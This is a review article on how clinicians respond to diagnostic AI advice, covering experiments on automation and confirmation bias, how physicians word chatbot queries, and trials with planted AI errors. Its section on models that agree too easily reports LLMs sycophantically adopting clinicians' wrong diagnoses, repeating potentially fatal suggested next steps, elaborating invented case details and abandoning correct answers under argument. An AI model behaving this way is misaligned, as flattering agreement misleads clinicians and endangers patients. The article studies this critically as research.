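If software shows what it based its answer on, a clinician may be able to tell when the answer is unreliable. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested this with nine vignettes of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. HealthDay (2023) reports that clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease, was to be the cause. They saw two vignettes without AI to establish their normal accuracy. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

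*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. The researchers first measured accuracy without AI, so the 11.3-point drop is a better estimate of the harm from bad advice than the larger differences found by Dratsch and Gaube, which also include whatever clinicians gained from correct advice.

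The explanations highlighted the parts of the image that the model had used. For the biased model, these were sometimes plainly irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The explanations gave clinicians a visible reason to distrust the prediction, but did not prevent the fall in accuracy. The clinicians may not have looked closely at the highlighted areas, or may not have realised that they were irrelevant. Jabbour argues that clinicians need explanations they can understand.

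In the study by Pesapane and colleagues, wrong AI recommendations misled radiologists about half as often when the recommendations came with heatmaps of the image. But the radiologists read the same mammograms in three rounds and saw the heatmaps only in the last. They might have improved partly because they had read the images before, although at least a month passed between rounds.

### Do clinicians look for support, or just accept the advice?

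Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice may have anchored physicians to a diagnosis and led them to look for features that matched it. Physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, and the difference was especially large on two X-rays that tested whether they knew to check behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs, where radiologists often miss abnormalities. This offers some support for the explanation, because a physician looking for signs of the suggested illness might never have checked those areas. But a physician who hardly looked at the image would also have missed those areas, and the researchers don't report where physicians looked.

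The physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. This suggests that they had not searched for evidence to support the advice, since finding it should have reassured them. Many may instead have had doubts but accepted the advice anyway, although their lower confidence may also mean that the X-rays they got wrong were harder. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* considers it plausible that AI encourages confirmation bias in breast imaging, but describes the direct evidence as limited.

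Deference explains more of the results. Clinicians who are unsure what an image shows may reasonably accept the software's answer if they believe it is at least as good as they are. This fits the results for early-stage residents and inexperienced radiologists, the lack of any difference between Dr. Johnson and CHEST-AI, and the radiologists who gave up a correct answer after the AI disagreed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they changed an assessment after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they cited overlooking a finding about as often as trusting the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mostly cited trust.

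Anchoring is a weaker explanation for the radiologists who changed their minds, because a radiologist who anchored on her own first answer would have kept it. Pesapane and colleagues nevertheless call these changes "anchoring-related revision bias". Anchoring could still have affected radiologists who saw the AI's category first.

Some participants may not have tried very hard. Gaube and colleagues told physicians that the whole study, including a questionnaire, would take 10 to 15 minutes, and offered them entry in a raffle. They acknowledge that people may have reviewed cases less carefully online. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists read faster as the experiment went on, though practice would also make them faster.

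In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave psychology students an easier task. The students viewed images made up of dark and light cells and decided which colour was more common, which showed whether the patient had an invented disease. The AI labelled 50 images correctly and ten wrongly, and those ten all had the same 40/60 mix of colours. Students with the AI misclassified 2.2 of the ten on average, compared with 0.7 among students without it. Because the task needed no medical knowledge, inattention or misplaced trust must have caused most of the extra errors. Still, the evidence was easy to read, and students with the AI usually followed it, classifying nearly eight of the ten correctly despite the wrong labels.

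In a second experiment, participants who had worked with the AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. Deference can't fully explain this, because the participants no longer had any advice to follow. They seem to have learned the wrong rule from the labels, and the same may have happened to the physicians who rated the drug after treating their 60 patients.

These results suggest that the errors most likely occurred mainly because people who couldn't easily judge the evidence deferred to the AI. One-sided search may also contribute when an abnormality is hard to find, but none of these experiments with images or vignettes recorded how participants searched.

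### Too many mistakes and no real patients

Sánchez points out that the simulated AI in the mammography experiment was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences. He concludes that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect would be in routine screening. The other experiments have a similar problem, since Gaube and colleagues made a quarter of their advice wrong and Pesapane and colleagues changed 30% of theirs.

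A high error rate in an experiment exaggerates how many wrong decisions clinicians would make in total, but it may make them less likely to follow any given piece of wrong advice. In the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had already caught one wrong diagnosis by the software were less likely to accept another. A radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions may be less cautious than one who has just seen several bad ones. The kind of error also matters. Gaube and colleagues chose wrong advice that physicians would find plausible, whereas a real system might also make mistakes that any radiologist would notice.

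The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had unusually good conditions for discovering the AI's error, because the label was meaningless for every patient and they saw each outcome immediately. In a hospital, the outcome may take months to appear, and a doctor may never hear what happened to patients she didn't treat. But a hospital doctor would also know the patient's history and could order tests. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying their results to practice.

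The lack of consequences could bias the results in either direction. With a real patient, a clinician might look at the image for longer or ask a colleague, as the doctors in the intensive-care simulation could by requesting a senior opinion. But she might also be short of time, and would have to justify overruling the software.

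## Experiments in which the AI agrees with a clinician's own mistake

The doctor treating the breathless patient may wrongly settle on pneumonia before she opens the software. If the software also suggests pneumonia, it has not caused her mistake, because she would have been wrong without it. By contrast, the radiologists in the study by Pesapane and colleagues who gave up a correct answer would have been right without the AI's recommendation.

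False confirmation does harm only when it stops a clinician from catching a mistake. Suppose 100 doctors wrongly suspect pneumonia in patients who have clots. Without the software, 20 of them would reconsider and order the scan, but only 5 do so after the software agrees with them. The software's agreement therefore caused 15 of the 95 missed clots. To measure this effect, researchers need to know how many doctors would have corrected themselves without the software.

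Forming a view before seeing the AI's suggestion gives a clinician some protection against AI errors, but not when the AI makes the same mistake she did. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues tested false confirmation with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation in a sample with too few tumour cells. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

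Each expert estimated 20 images alone. Two weeks later they estimated the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen and coloured dots showing which cells it had counted. The AI was a real model that did very well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown and blurred once three-quarters of the time had passed.

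Rosbach and colleagues first picked out 216 of the 560 AI-aided estimates. In these, the final figure was more than five percentage points off, and the expert's first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. They then compared the gap between the first estimate and the AI's figure with the gap that remained at the end. The slope was 0.61, so an expert who started 10 points from the AI typically finished about 6 points from it. The researchers took this as a sign of confirmation bias, since experts ended up closest to the AI when it had shared their mistake. (Their published formula subtracts one gap the other way round, but the result makes sense only if both run in the same direction.)

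An expert who never looked at the AI's figure would have produced the same pattern. If her first estimate is 60% and she sticks to it, she ends 5 points away when the AI's figure is 55% and 30 points away when it is 30%. Her final distance from the AI's figure always equals her initial distance, so her slope is 1. Someone who always moves halfway to the AI's figure has a slope of 0.5. A slope of 0.61 means that the experts moved about 39% of the way on average, but it doesn't show that they gave more weight to advice that agreed with them. The researchers also found a slope of 0.52 among the 203 estimates that ended within five points of the truth, so the pattern isn't limited to mistakes.

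Rosbach and colleagues ran a second analysis to address this problem. They took cases where the first and final estimates were both more than five points off, split them by how close the AI's estimate was to the first one, and calculated how much weight the first estimate and the AI's estimate each had in the final one. The standard errors in brackets show how uncertain each weight is.

| | AI within 15 points of first estimate | AI further away |
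|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

This is a much better test, because people who ignore the AI, or always move the same share of the way towards it, should have the same weights in both columns. The experts seem to have given the AI more weight when it was close to their own view, but the difference between 0.60 and 0.43 is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

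The large uncertainty in the first column is hard to avoid. If an expert estimates 40% and the AI then gives 42%, a final answer of 41% shows little about whether she followed the AI or her own estimate. In their 2026 paper on the experiment, Rosbach and colleagues warn that such weights become hard to interpret when a person and an adviser draw on the same information. The two columns also differ in case selection as well as closeness. The researchers kept a case in the first only if the AI was wrong by more than five points and everyone had erred in the same direction, but they did not apply this rule to the second.

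Another measure of reliance was slightly higher when the AI was close, at 0.55 compared with 0.49. It divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between her new answer and the AI's figure. If the expert and the AI both said 40% and she later answers 45%, she scores 5/(5 + 5), or 0.5, even though she moved away from the AI's figure. The measure is therefore least informative when the AI agrees with the expert's first answer, which is the case that matters most for false confirmation.

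The difference in confidence is larger, but agreement from a competent source should make people more confident. The images on which the AI and the expert agreed may also have looked easier from the start. Rosbach and colleagues also collected confidence ratings without AI, so they could compare each expert's confidence on the same image with and without it, but they report only the overall rise, from 3.30 to 3.64.

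### What the countdown changed

Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure had weakened confirmation bias, although they had expected the opposite. The slope fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, while the measure of reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55. Perhaps hurried experts accepted the AI's figure whether or not it matched their own.

But the drop in the slope and the increase in reliance are largely the same result. A slope of 0.65 means that experts moved 35% of the way to the AI, and a slope of 0.56 means 44%. If experts rely on the AI more, the slope has to fall, whatever happens to their bias. The drop is also small enough to be due to chance. The increase in reliance is better supported, because it also appeared when the researchers compared each expert's own averages with and without the countdown.

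Relying on the AI more when rushed was fairly sensible. According to the 2026 paper, the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Pathologists in a real laboratory are more likely to face a large pile of samples than a time limit on each one, so they might react differently.

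### Correct estimates that the AI overturned

The 2026 analysis by Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases in which the AI contradicted the expert. It used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the level required for one kind of DNA sequencing, and scored an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of the cut-off. Experts switched to the AI's side of the cut-off in 67 of 560 cases. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. The AI had reduced the average error, but by this measure it introduced more mistakes than it corrected.

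The 38 cases are 7% of all the estimates, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The chance that a wrong AI figure would overturn a right judgment must therefore have been higher than 7%. But some experts might have changed a right judgment to a wrong one on a second look even without the AI.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often readers contradict themselves. In the study, 13 doctors read 100 ear images alone and again three months later with AI. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's in 801 readings, but 33 of these went from right to wrong in the second round. The researchers attributed these changes to the readers' own inconsistency. Without a second unaided round, neither study can show how many of its changes the AI caused.

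Among the pathologists, 19 judgments were overturned with the countdown and 19 without it. The final estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but with 19 cases in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

Experience and confidence had small effects. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience. It fell by 0.03 with each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, a result of borderline statistical significance. It rose by 0.08 with each extra point of confidence reported with the AI on screen. Experts who felt reassured may have relied on the AI more, or those who adopted its figure may have felt surer because their estimates now matched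 the AI's.

An experienced pathologist's independent judgment helps when the AI gives a wrong figure that differs from hers, but not when the AI makes the same mistake she did.

### Doctors predicting ear infections

In Rosenbacke (2025), *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, 11 Swedish doctors from various specialties used seven risk factors, such as breastfeeding and earlier infections, to judge which of ten young children would have recurrent ear infections. They first answered alone. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's prediction, and again after seeing how much weight the AI gave each factor. Rosenbacke had arranged for the AI to be wrong about four of the ten children but told the doctors that it was validated and met national guidelines.

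The AI agreed with 24 wrong diagnoses, and no doctor changed any of them after seeing its prediction. One doctor corrected a diagnosis after seeing the explanations. When the AI disagreed with a doctor, its prediction led the doctor to change the diagnosis in 15 of 51 cases.

Rosenbacke concludes that false confirmation accounted for 29 of the 47 errors that remained at the end, or about two-thirds. But in six of those 29 cases, the doctor had been right until the AI's prediction changed their mind, so the explanation then confirmed an error that the AI had introduced. Without those six, false confirmation accounts for 23 of the 47 errors, or about half.

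The doctors made those 23 errors before the AI gave any advice. They also kept 34 of the 35 correct diagnoses that the AI agreed with, and they answered in a single session with no new facts about the child. A doctor who ignored the AI would also have kept their diagnoses, and two of the 11 doctors never followed its advice. A doctor who believed what Rosenbacke had said about the AI would have had good reason to feel more confident when it agreed.

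The doctors and the AI agreed in 59 cases and were right in 35 of them (59%), while the AI alone was right 60% of the time. The doctors had been right only half the time on their own, so their agreement added no information, though they couldn't have known this.

The best evidence of bias comes from what the doctors said as they worked. One explained, "I don't change where I'm already correct", treating the AI's agreement as proof of being correct. Only one doctor rechecked cases for mistakes after the AI had agreed. This suggests that agreement can lead doctors to stop checking, but nobody recorded whether they would have rechecked those cases if the AI had given no recommendation. Rosenbacke accepts that proving a bias would take a different design.

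### Psychologists and explanations

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) used vignettes to study how mental health professionals and psychology students assess patients and decide what care they need. Participants received a recommendation from a mock AI. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more willing to accept it, when it matched their first diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical when it didn't.

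Participants don't need to trust the AI to accept a recommendation they have already made themselves, so the result on acceptance has the same weakness as the slope in the pathology experiment. The result on trust is more interesting, but trusting matching advice more can also be reasonable. If a psychologist has good grounds for thinking that a patient is depressed, she has some reason to doubt an AI recommendation that conflicts with that diagnosis. An expert usually has better grounds than a student and should doubt it more. The study would be stronger evidence of bias if it showed that participants trusted matching advice more than the quality of their own judgment warranted.

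An experiment by Wysocki and colleagues (2023) may come closer to what psychologists mean by confirmation bias. According to Rosbach and colleagues, clinicians decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19 and were shown an AI's predictions with explanations. The clinicians used the explanations to justify decisions they had already made but didn't abandon those decisions when the explanations contradicted them.

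Nickerson's account predicts that people will use a kind of evidence when it supports their view and drop the same kind when it doesn't. Still, people often give reasons that didn't influence their decision, and a clinician may have rejected an explanation because it was poor. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians equally good explanations for and against their first decision and asking them to rate each one's quality.

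### Why shared mistakes make agreement weaker evidence

Agreement between the doctor and the software is strong evidence that they are right if their mistakes are unrelated, because they will seldom make the same one. The evidence is weaker if they tend to go wrong with the same patients.

Figures from a skin cancer experiment show how much weaker. In it, 109 doctors tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI that explained its answers. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, sorted the results like this:

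| First diagnosis | AI's answer | Cases | Doctor changed the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agreed | 853 | 58 (7%) |
| Wrong | Agreed | 150 | 19 (13%) |
| Right | Disagreed | 146 | 64 (44%) |
| Wrong | Disagreed | 359 | 199 (55%) |

These doctors corrected 19 of the 150 mistakes that the AI had endorsed, while the doctors in the ear infection study corrected only one of 24. These doctors had at least two weeks between readings, so some of their 19 corrections may have come from taking a fresh look or from inconsistency.

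The doctors and the AI in Wies and colleagues' study tended to be wrong on the same cases, although the paper describes their correctness as independent because the doctors gave their first diagnosis without seeing the AI's. By the paper's own counts, the doctors were wrong in 51% of the cases that the AI got wrong and 30% of those it got right. Both were wrong in 150 cases, compared with about 100 if their mistakes had been unrelated, presumably because some moles are hard for anyone to classify.

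The doctors' unaided diagnoses were right 66% of the time overall and 85% of the time when the AI agreed with them, so agreement was still evidence that a diagnosis was right. If the AI's mistakes had been unrelated to the doctors', agreed diagnoses would have been right 89% of the time. A doctor who assumed the mistakes were unrelated would therefore have expected 11 in every 100 agreed diagnoses to be wrong, when 15 were.

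The doctor and the software could share more mistakes when they work from the same incomplete record, which may also lead her to count the same finding twice. The overlap could be larger still when a chatbot picks up the doctor's guess from how she words her question.

Shared mistakes matter to a dispute about whether an AI can give a second opinion. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues in *AI and XAI second opinion* (2024), Kempt and Nagel would allow this unless the AI's conclusion differs significantly from the first doctor's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether the AI agrees or not. Under the first rule, nobody would have reviewed the 150 shared mistakes in the skin cancer experiment. Under the second, a human colleague would have reviewed them along with the 853 cases in which both were right, but might have found the same moles difficult. Whether the extra review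 is worth the effort depends on how dangerous a missed case is and how often a second person would catch it.

### How to tell bias from good sense

Asking for probabilities would reveal much more than asking for a final diagnosis. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 70% chance of pneumonia and a 30% chance of a clot. If the software is right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, its answer should multiply or divide her odds of pneumonia by four. The table gives her new estimate of the chance of pneumonia under four ways of responding:

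| | Software says "pneumonia" | Software says "clot" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the software | 70% | 70% |
| Gives it the right weight | 90% | 37% |
| Gives it too little weight either way | 82% | 54% |
| Gives it full weight only when it agrees | 90% | 54% |

Only the last row shows confirmation bias. But if a researcher recorded just the final diagnosis, the doctors in the first, third and fourth rows would look the same, because all three would stay with pneumonia whatever the software said. Only the doctor who weighs the advice correctly would switch.

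Researchers running such an experiment would first collect each doctor's estimate, then randomly assign the software to agree, disagree or give no answer. Random assignment would keep agreement from being more common in easy cases, as it may have been in the pathology experiment. The doctors given no answer would review the case again unaided, which would show how many doctors catch their own mistakes and how much their answers change on a second look.

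Researchers could also vary how much evidence the software's agreement provides. They might tell some doctors that the software had worked from a separate scan, and others that it had only read their own notes. Doctors in the second group would have little reason to become more confident when it agreed. If their confidence rose as much as the first group's, a reasonable response to the evidence could not explain the increase.

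Even then, the experiment would measure only how doctors weigh an answer. To find out whether agreement also stops them from looking for more evidence, researchers would have to let them order further tests, such as the scan that could show a clot.

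## Trials and records of clinicians using chatbots

A doctor who consults a chatbot chooses which facts about the patient to give it. Suppose the doctor treating the breathless patient types, "Fever, cough, short of breath, probably pneumonia. Which antibiotic?" She has left out the swollen calf and the knee operation, so the chatbot is less likely to bring up a clot. She has also asked about treatment while the diagnosis is still uncertain. The chatbot's answer can repeat her guess and reflect her omissions, whereas in most of the earlier experiments the software's answer didn't depend on what the doctor thought.

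If she has doubts, she can ask the chatbot a follow-up question, but verification means checking its advice against a different source. A follow-up may still help, since asking "What else could this be?" would probably prompt it to mention a clot. But the chatbot still has only the information she typed, and its second answer may build on its first.

Chatbots can also elaborate on mistakes in the question. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who put one false detail, such as an invented laboratory value or physical sign, into each of 300 written cases. Six LLMs elaborated on the false details in 50% to 82% of their answers, depending on the model and the instructions. If the doctor types that an old football injury explains the swollen calf, the chatbot may repeat that explanation and add reasons for it.

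### What physicians type

Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, interviewed 22 American physicians who had worked through written cases with GPT-4. They then read the chat logs for 253 cases from two earlier trials, including one by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They sorted the cases by how much of the patient's story the physician had given the model:

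| Approach | What the physician entered | A reason physicians gave |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-paster | The whole case | It took less effort than writing a question |
| Selective copy-paster | Chosen sections of the case | The full case might overwhelm the model |
| Summarizer | A summary in their own words | It kept irrelevant details out |
| Searcher | Queries of no more than a sentence | They needed one specific answer |

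All the physicians except those who copied and pasted the full case chose which evidence the chatbot saw. One described entering "what looked like the relevant information to me". A physician who already suspects pneumonia will find a fever more relevant than a knee operation. Another physician, who tried both summarizing and copy-pasting, noticed that the chatbot picked up details from the full case that the summary had "glossed over".

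The clearest account of a confirmatory query came from a physician who told the chatbot which answer they intended to give and asked only about that diagnosis. "I wanted to see if the data supported that," the physician said, adding that they hadn't wanted a computer to give them a diagnosis at the start.

Copy-pasting and searching were the most common approaches, but the logs don't show how often physicians searched for confirmation. Siden and colleagues had hoped to classify what physicians asked the model to do, but couldn't identify it reliably. They classified each case by the largest amount of text entered, so if a physician pasted in everything and then asked "So this is pneumonia?", the case would count as copy-pasting. No approach was associated with higher scores, but physicians chose their own approach and may have typed short queries mainly when they already knew the answer.

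Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, had twelve American clinicians think aloud as they used an LLM on two cases about treating severe infections in transplant patients. In 86% of the encounters, the clinicians used the model to look up facts, not to discuss the decision. In 70%, they scanned the answer for particular words or numbers without reading all of it. One hospital doctor was "looking for the part that tells me if what I'm doing is okay". This doctor had announced a complete antibiotic plan before asking about the dose of one drug, and stopped reading at the dose, although the answer went on to suggest other treatments.

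That looks like confirmation bias, because the doctor skipped evidence about alternatives that was on the screen. But a narrow query isn't necessarily a confirmatory one. Another participant asked about the "contraindications and side effects" of two antibiotics, and the answer could easily have ruled out the one they preferred. It is also normal to look up a dose after choosing a drug. In 82% of encounters the clinicians gave the model plenty of detail about the patient, so they narrowed their search mostly through what they asked and read. With two cases per clinician, these percentages come from at most 24 encounters.

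Rahdari and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about how they make decisions. Surprisingly, "maximizers", whose answers indicated that they struggle to commit to an option and search longer for alternatives, tended to use the model to validate a plan they had already worked out. "Satisficers", who settle more easily for a good enough option, more often used it to compare treatments. Twelve people are too few to establish a link with personality, but the finding suggests that a careful clinician may use a chatbot as a final check and read only enough of the answer to confirm the plan.

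Some clinicians describe a broader use of chatbots. The German trainees interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically formed their own view before asking an LLM to verify or challenge it. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one said. Asking an LLM what they have overlooked is a good way for trainees to search for evidence.

A chatbot connected to the patient's record can also select some of the evidence a doctor sees. According to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, summarising was the most common use of one such tool, at 29.5% of conversations, and emergency doctors in particular used it to prepare for consultations. A doctor who starts from a summary may never learn what it left out. But the researchers classified conversations by their title and first message, so these records can't show whether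 doctors went on to look for support for a diagnosis.

### Models that agree too easily

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* attributes it partly to training that rewards the answers users like. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem they call content steering, in which a model presents diagnoses or tests from the clinician's message as its own analysis. This may be harder to notice than sycophancy because it looks like an independent opinion.

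Lopez and colleagues tested 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with an expert clinician's lists and an instruction to do its own analysis. At least three of the model's diagnoses matched the expert's in 65.8% of runs before it received the expert's lists and in 93.5% afterwards. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

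The change in next steps could affect which evidence a doctor looks for. If she proposes a chest X-ray and a sputum sample, the chatbot may recommend both, and she may feel she has covered everything without the scan. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes something similar with real physicians. In an analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it went first.

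When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, although Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from copying. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often, on average, than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points in the basic mode but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy hardly changed.

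The researchers also gave the models harmful next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, and 29.6% of them in more than half the runs. Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11.1% of them at least once.

Lopez and colleagues then tested how the models responded to argument. The simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one. The middle columns of this table give the results, and the last two show what a doctor could conclude from the model's reaction, assuming that either she or the model was right at first, with equal probability.

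| Model | Gave in when the doctor was right | Gave in when the doctor was wrong | Chance the doctor is right if the model gives in | Chance the doctor is right if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 51% | Close to 0% |
| GPT-5, basic mode | 86% | 46% | 65% | 20% |
| GPT-5, with more reasoning | 26% | 6% | 81% | 44% |

GPT-4o changed its answer to agree with the doctor nearly every time, so a doctor learned almost nothing from persuading it. GPT-5 with more reasoning seldom changed its answer, and when it did, the doctor was usually right. A doctor learned much less when it kept its answer, because it also did that in response to most of the correct arguments. A doctor can't judge how much a chatbot's agreement supports her view unless she knows how readily it changes its answer.

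The effect of giving reasons also differed between models. GPT-5 in its basic mode abandoned a correct diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and 17% of the time when the clinician only asserted it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the correct diagnosis 43% of the time when given reasons and 74% of the time when given only an assertion. Expressing the clinician's doubt helped more reliably. When the researchers added a statement that the clinician wasn't confident, GPT-5 no longer abandoned correct diagnoses when given a misleading list, and it still benefited from an expert's list.

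Somewhat newer models can also be misled. In March 2026, the dental radiology researchers tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 cases. The models were right in 53.5% to 65.0% of cases when the prompt was neutral, but in only 28.5% to 44.0% when it added that a specialist considered the finding consistent with a diagnosis that was actually wrong. Extra reasoning features might have helped, as they did with GPT-5, but the researchers had left them off.

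Deferring to the specialist wasn't necessarily sycophantic, though. Accepting a specialist's opinion may be reasonable for a model that is right about 60% of the time, and the model could not have detected that the researchers had invented this one. More worryingly, the models' stated confidence after the false opinion was not detectably lower for wrong answers than for right ones, so a doctor who had passed on a colleague's mistake would have had no warning from it.

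### Physicians given planted errors

These tests show how models respond to clinicians. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied how clinicians respond to a model in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. Half the physicians were offered the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

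Bihorac describes one case in which a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse through the day. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation instead gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited the result of an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, although the physicians had not been given any electromyogram results.

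Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice each physician had received. Physicians given accurate recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given accurate advice and 76.1% in the group given some flawed advice.

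Those averages understate the harm from each planted error, because half the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If both groups did equally well on cases with sound advice, the second group must have averaged about 62% on the three flawed cases, 23 points below the first group's average. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores on the flawed cases would have dropped by an average of about 33 points.

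The physicians could have caught the invented electromyogram by rereading the case. The trial's registration, available from Veeva, describes the planned errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. Because the physicians had the whole case in front of them, a test that appeared only in the recommendation should have made them suspicious. In a hospital, a doctor might reasonably suppose that software connected to the patient's record had found a result she hadn't seen.

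The trial is good evidence that flawed advice led physicians into error, but it doesn't show that they searched one-sidedly. The researchers planted the errors in advance, so the physicians' own questions couldn't have produced them. A physician who accepted the electromyogram had also received false evidence, as had the physicians in Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment. Even if she had read everything in the case, she would have lost marks for her evidence and next steps as well as her diagnosis. As Bihorac points out, every physician took the course, so nobody can tell how much the training helped.

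Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since run a similar trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they report that all 72 physicians had access to recommendations with errors in three of six cases, and that those who also saw accuracy ratings for the advice scored 7.6 points higher. The trial had no error-free group for comparison, so it can't show how much harm the wrong advice did. A better model should make fewer errors in practice, but because the researchers supplied the errors, physicians in such a trial would still see them in three of six cases.

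### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an AI assistant that advised doctors while they were still gathering evidence. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations online. GPT-4o played the patients and answered only what the doctor asked. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the assistant listened in and displayed a changing list of diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. The assistant was made by Medsys AI and ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In the other 120 consultations, the doctors worked without help.

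The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 points (plausible range 2.7 to 22.6). The first diagnosis was correct in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but that difference could be due to chance.

Medsys AI supplied the software licence and appears among the authors' affiliations. The comparison also favoured the product, because the doctors without it couldn't consult guidelines, websites or colleagues, which they could do in an ordinary clinic. However, three independent doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing which consultations had used the assistant, and the researchers have published their data.

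The assistant also ran in the background during the consultations without help, where the doctors couldn't see it. This reveals how often doctors would have agreed with its mistakes anyway, which was missing from the experiments on false confirmation. The table uses the unadjusted counts:

| | Assistant hidden | Assistant visible |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's first diagnosis agreed with a right suggestion | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
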